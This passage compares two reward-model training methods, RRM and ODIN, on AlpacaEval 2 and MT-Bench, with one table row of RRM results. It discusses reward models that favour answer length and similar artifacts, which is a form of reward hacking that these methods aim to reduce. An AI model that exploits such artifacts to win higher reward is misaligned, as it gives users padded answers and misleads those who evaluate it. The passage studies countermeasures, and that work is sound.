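| RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 | 8.31 |

ODIN, which targets only length, shortened the answers most. RRM did better on AlpacaEval 2 even after adjustment for length, perhaps because it also addresses other artifacts, and the two were nearly equal on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues developed RRM and ran ODIN themselves, so the small differences between the two methods are weak evidence for either. Both did much better than the ordinary reward model on MT-Bench and on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.
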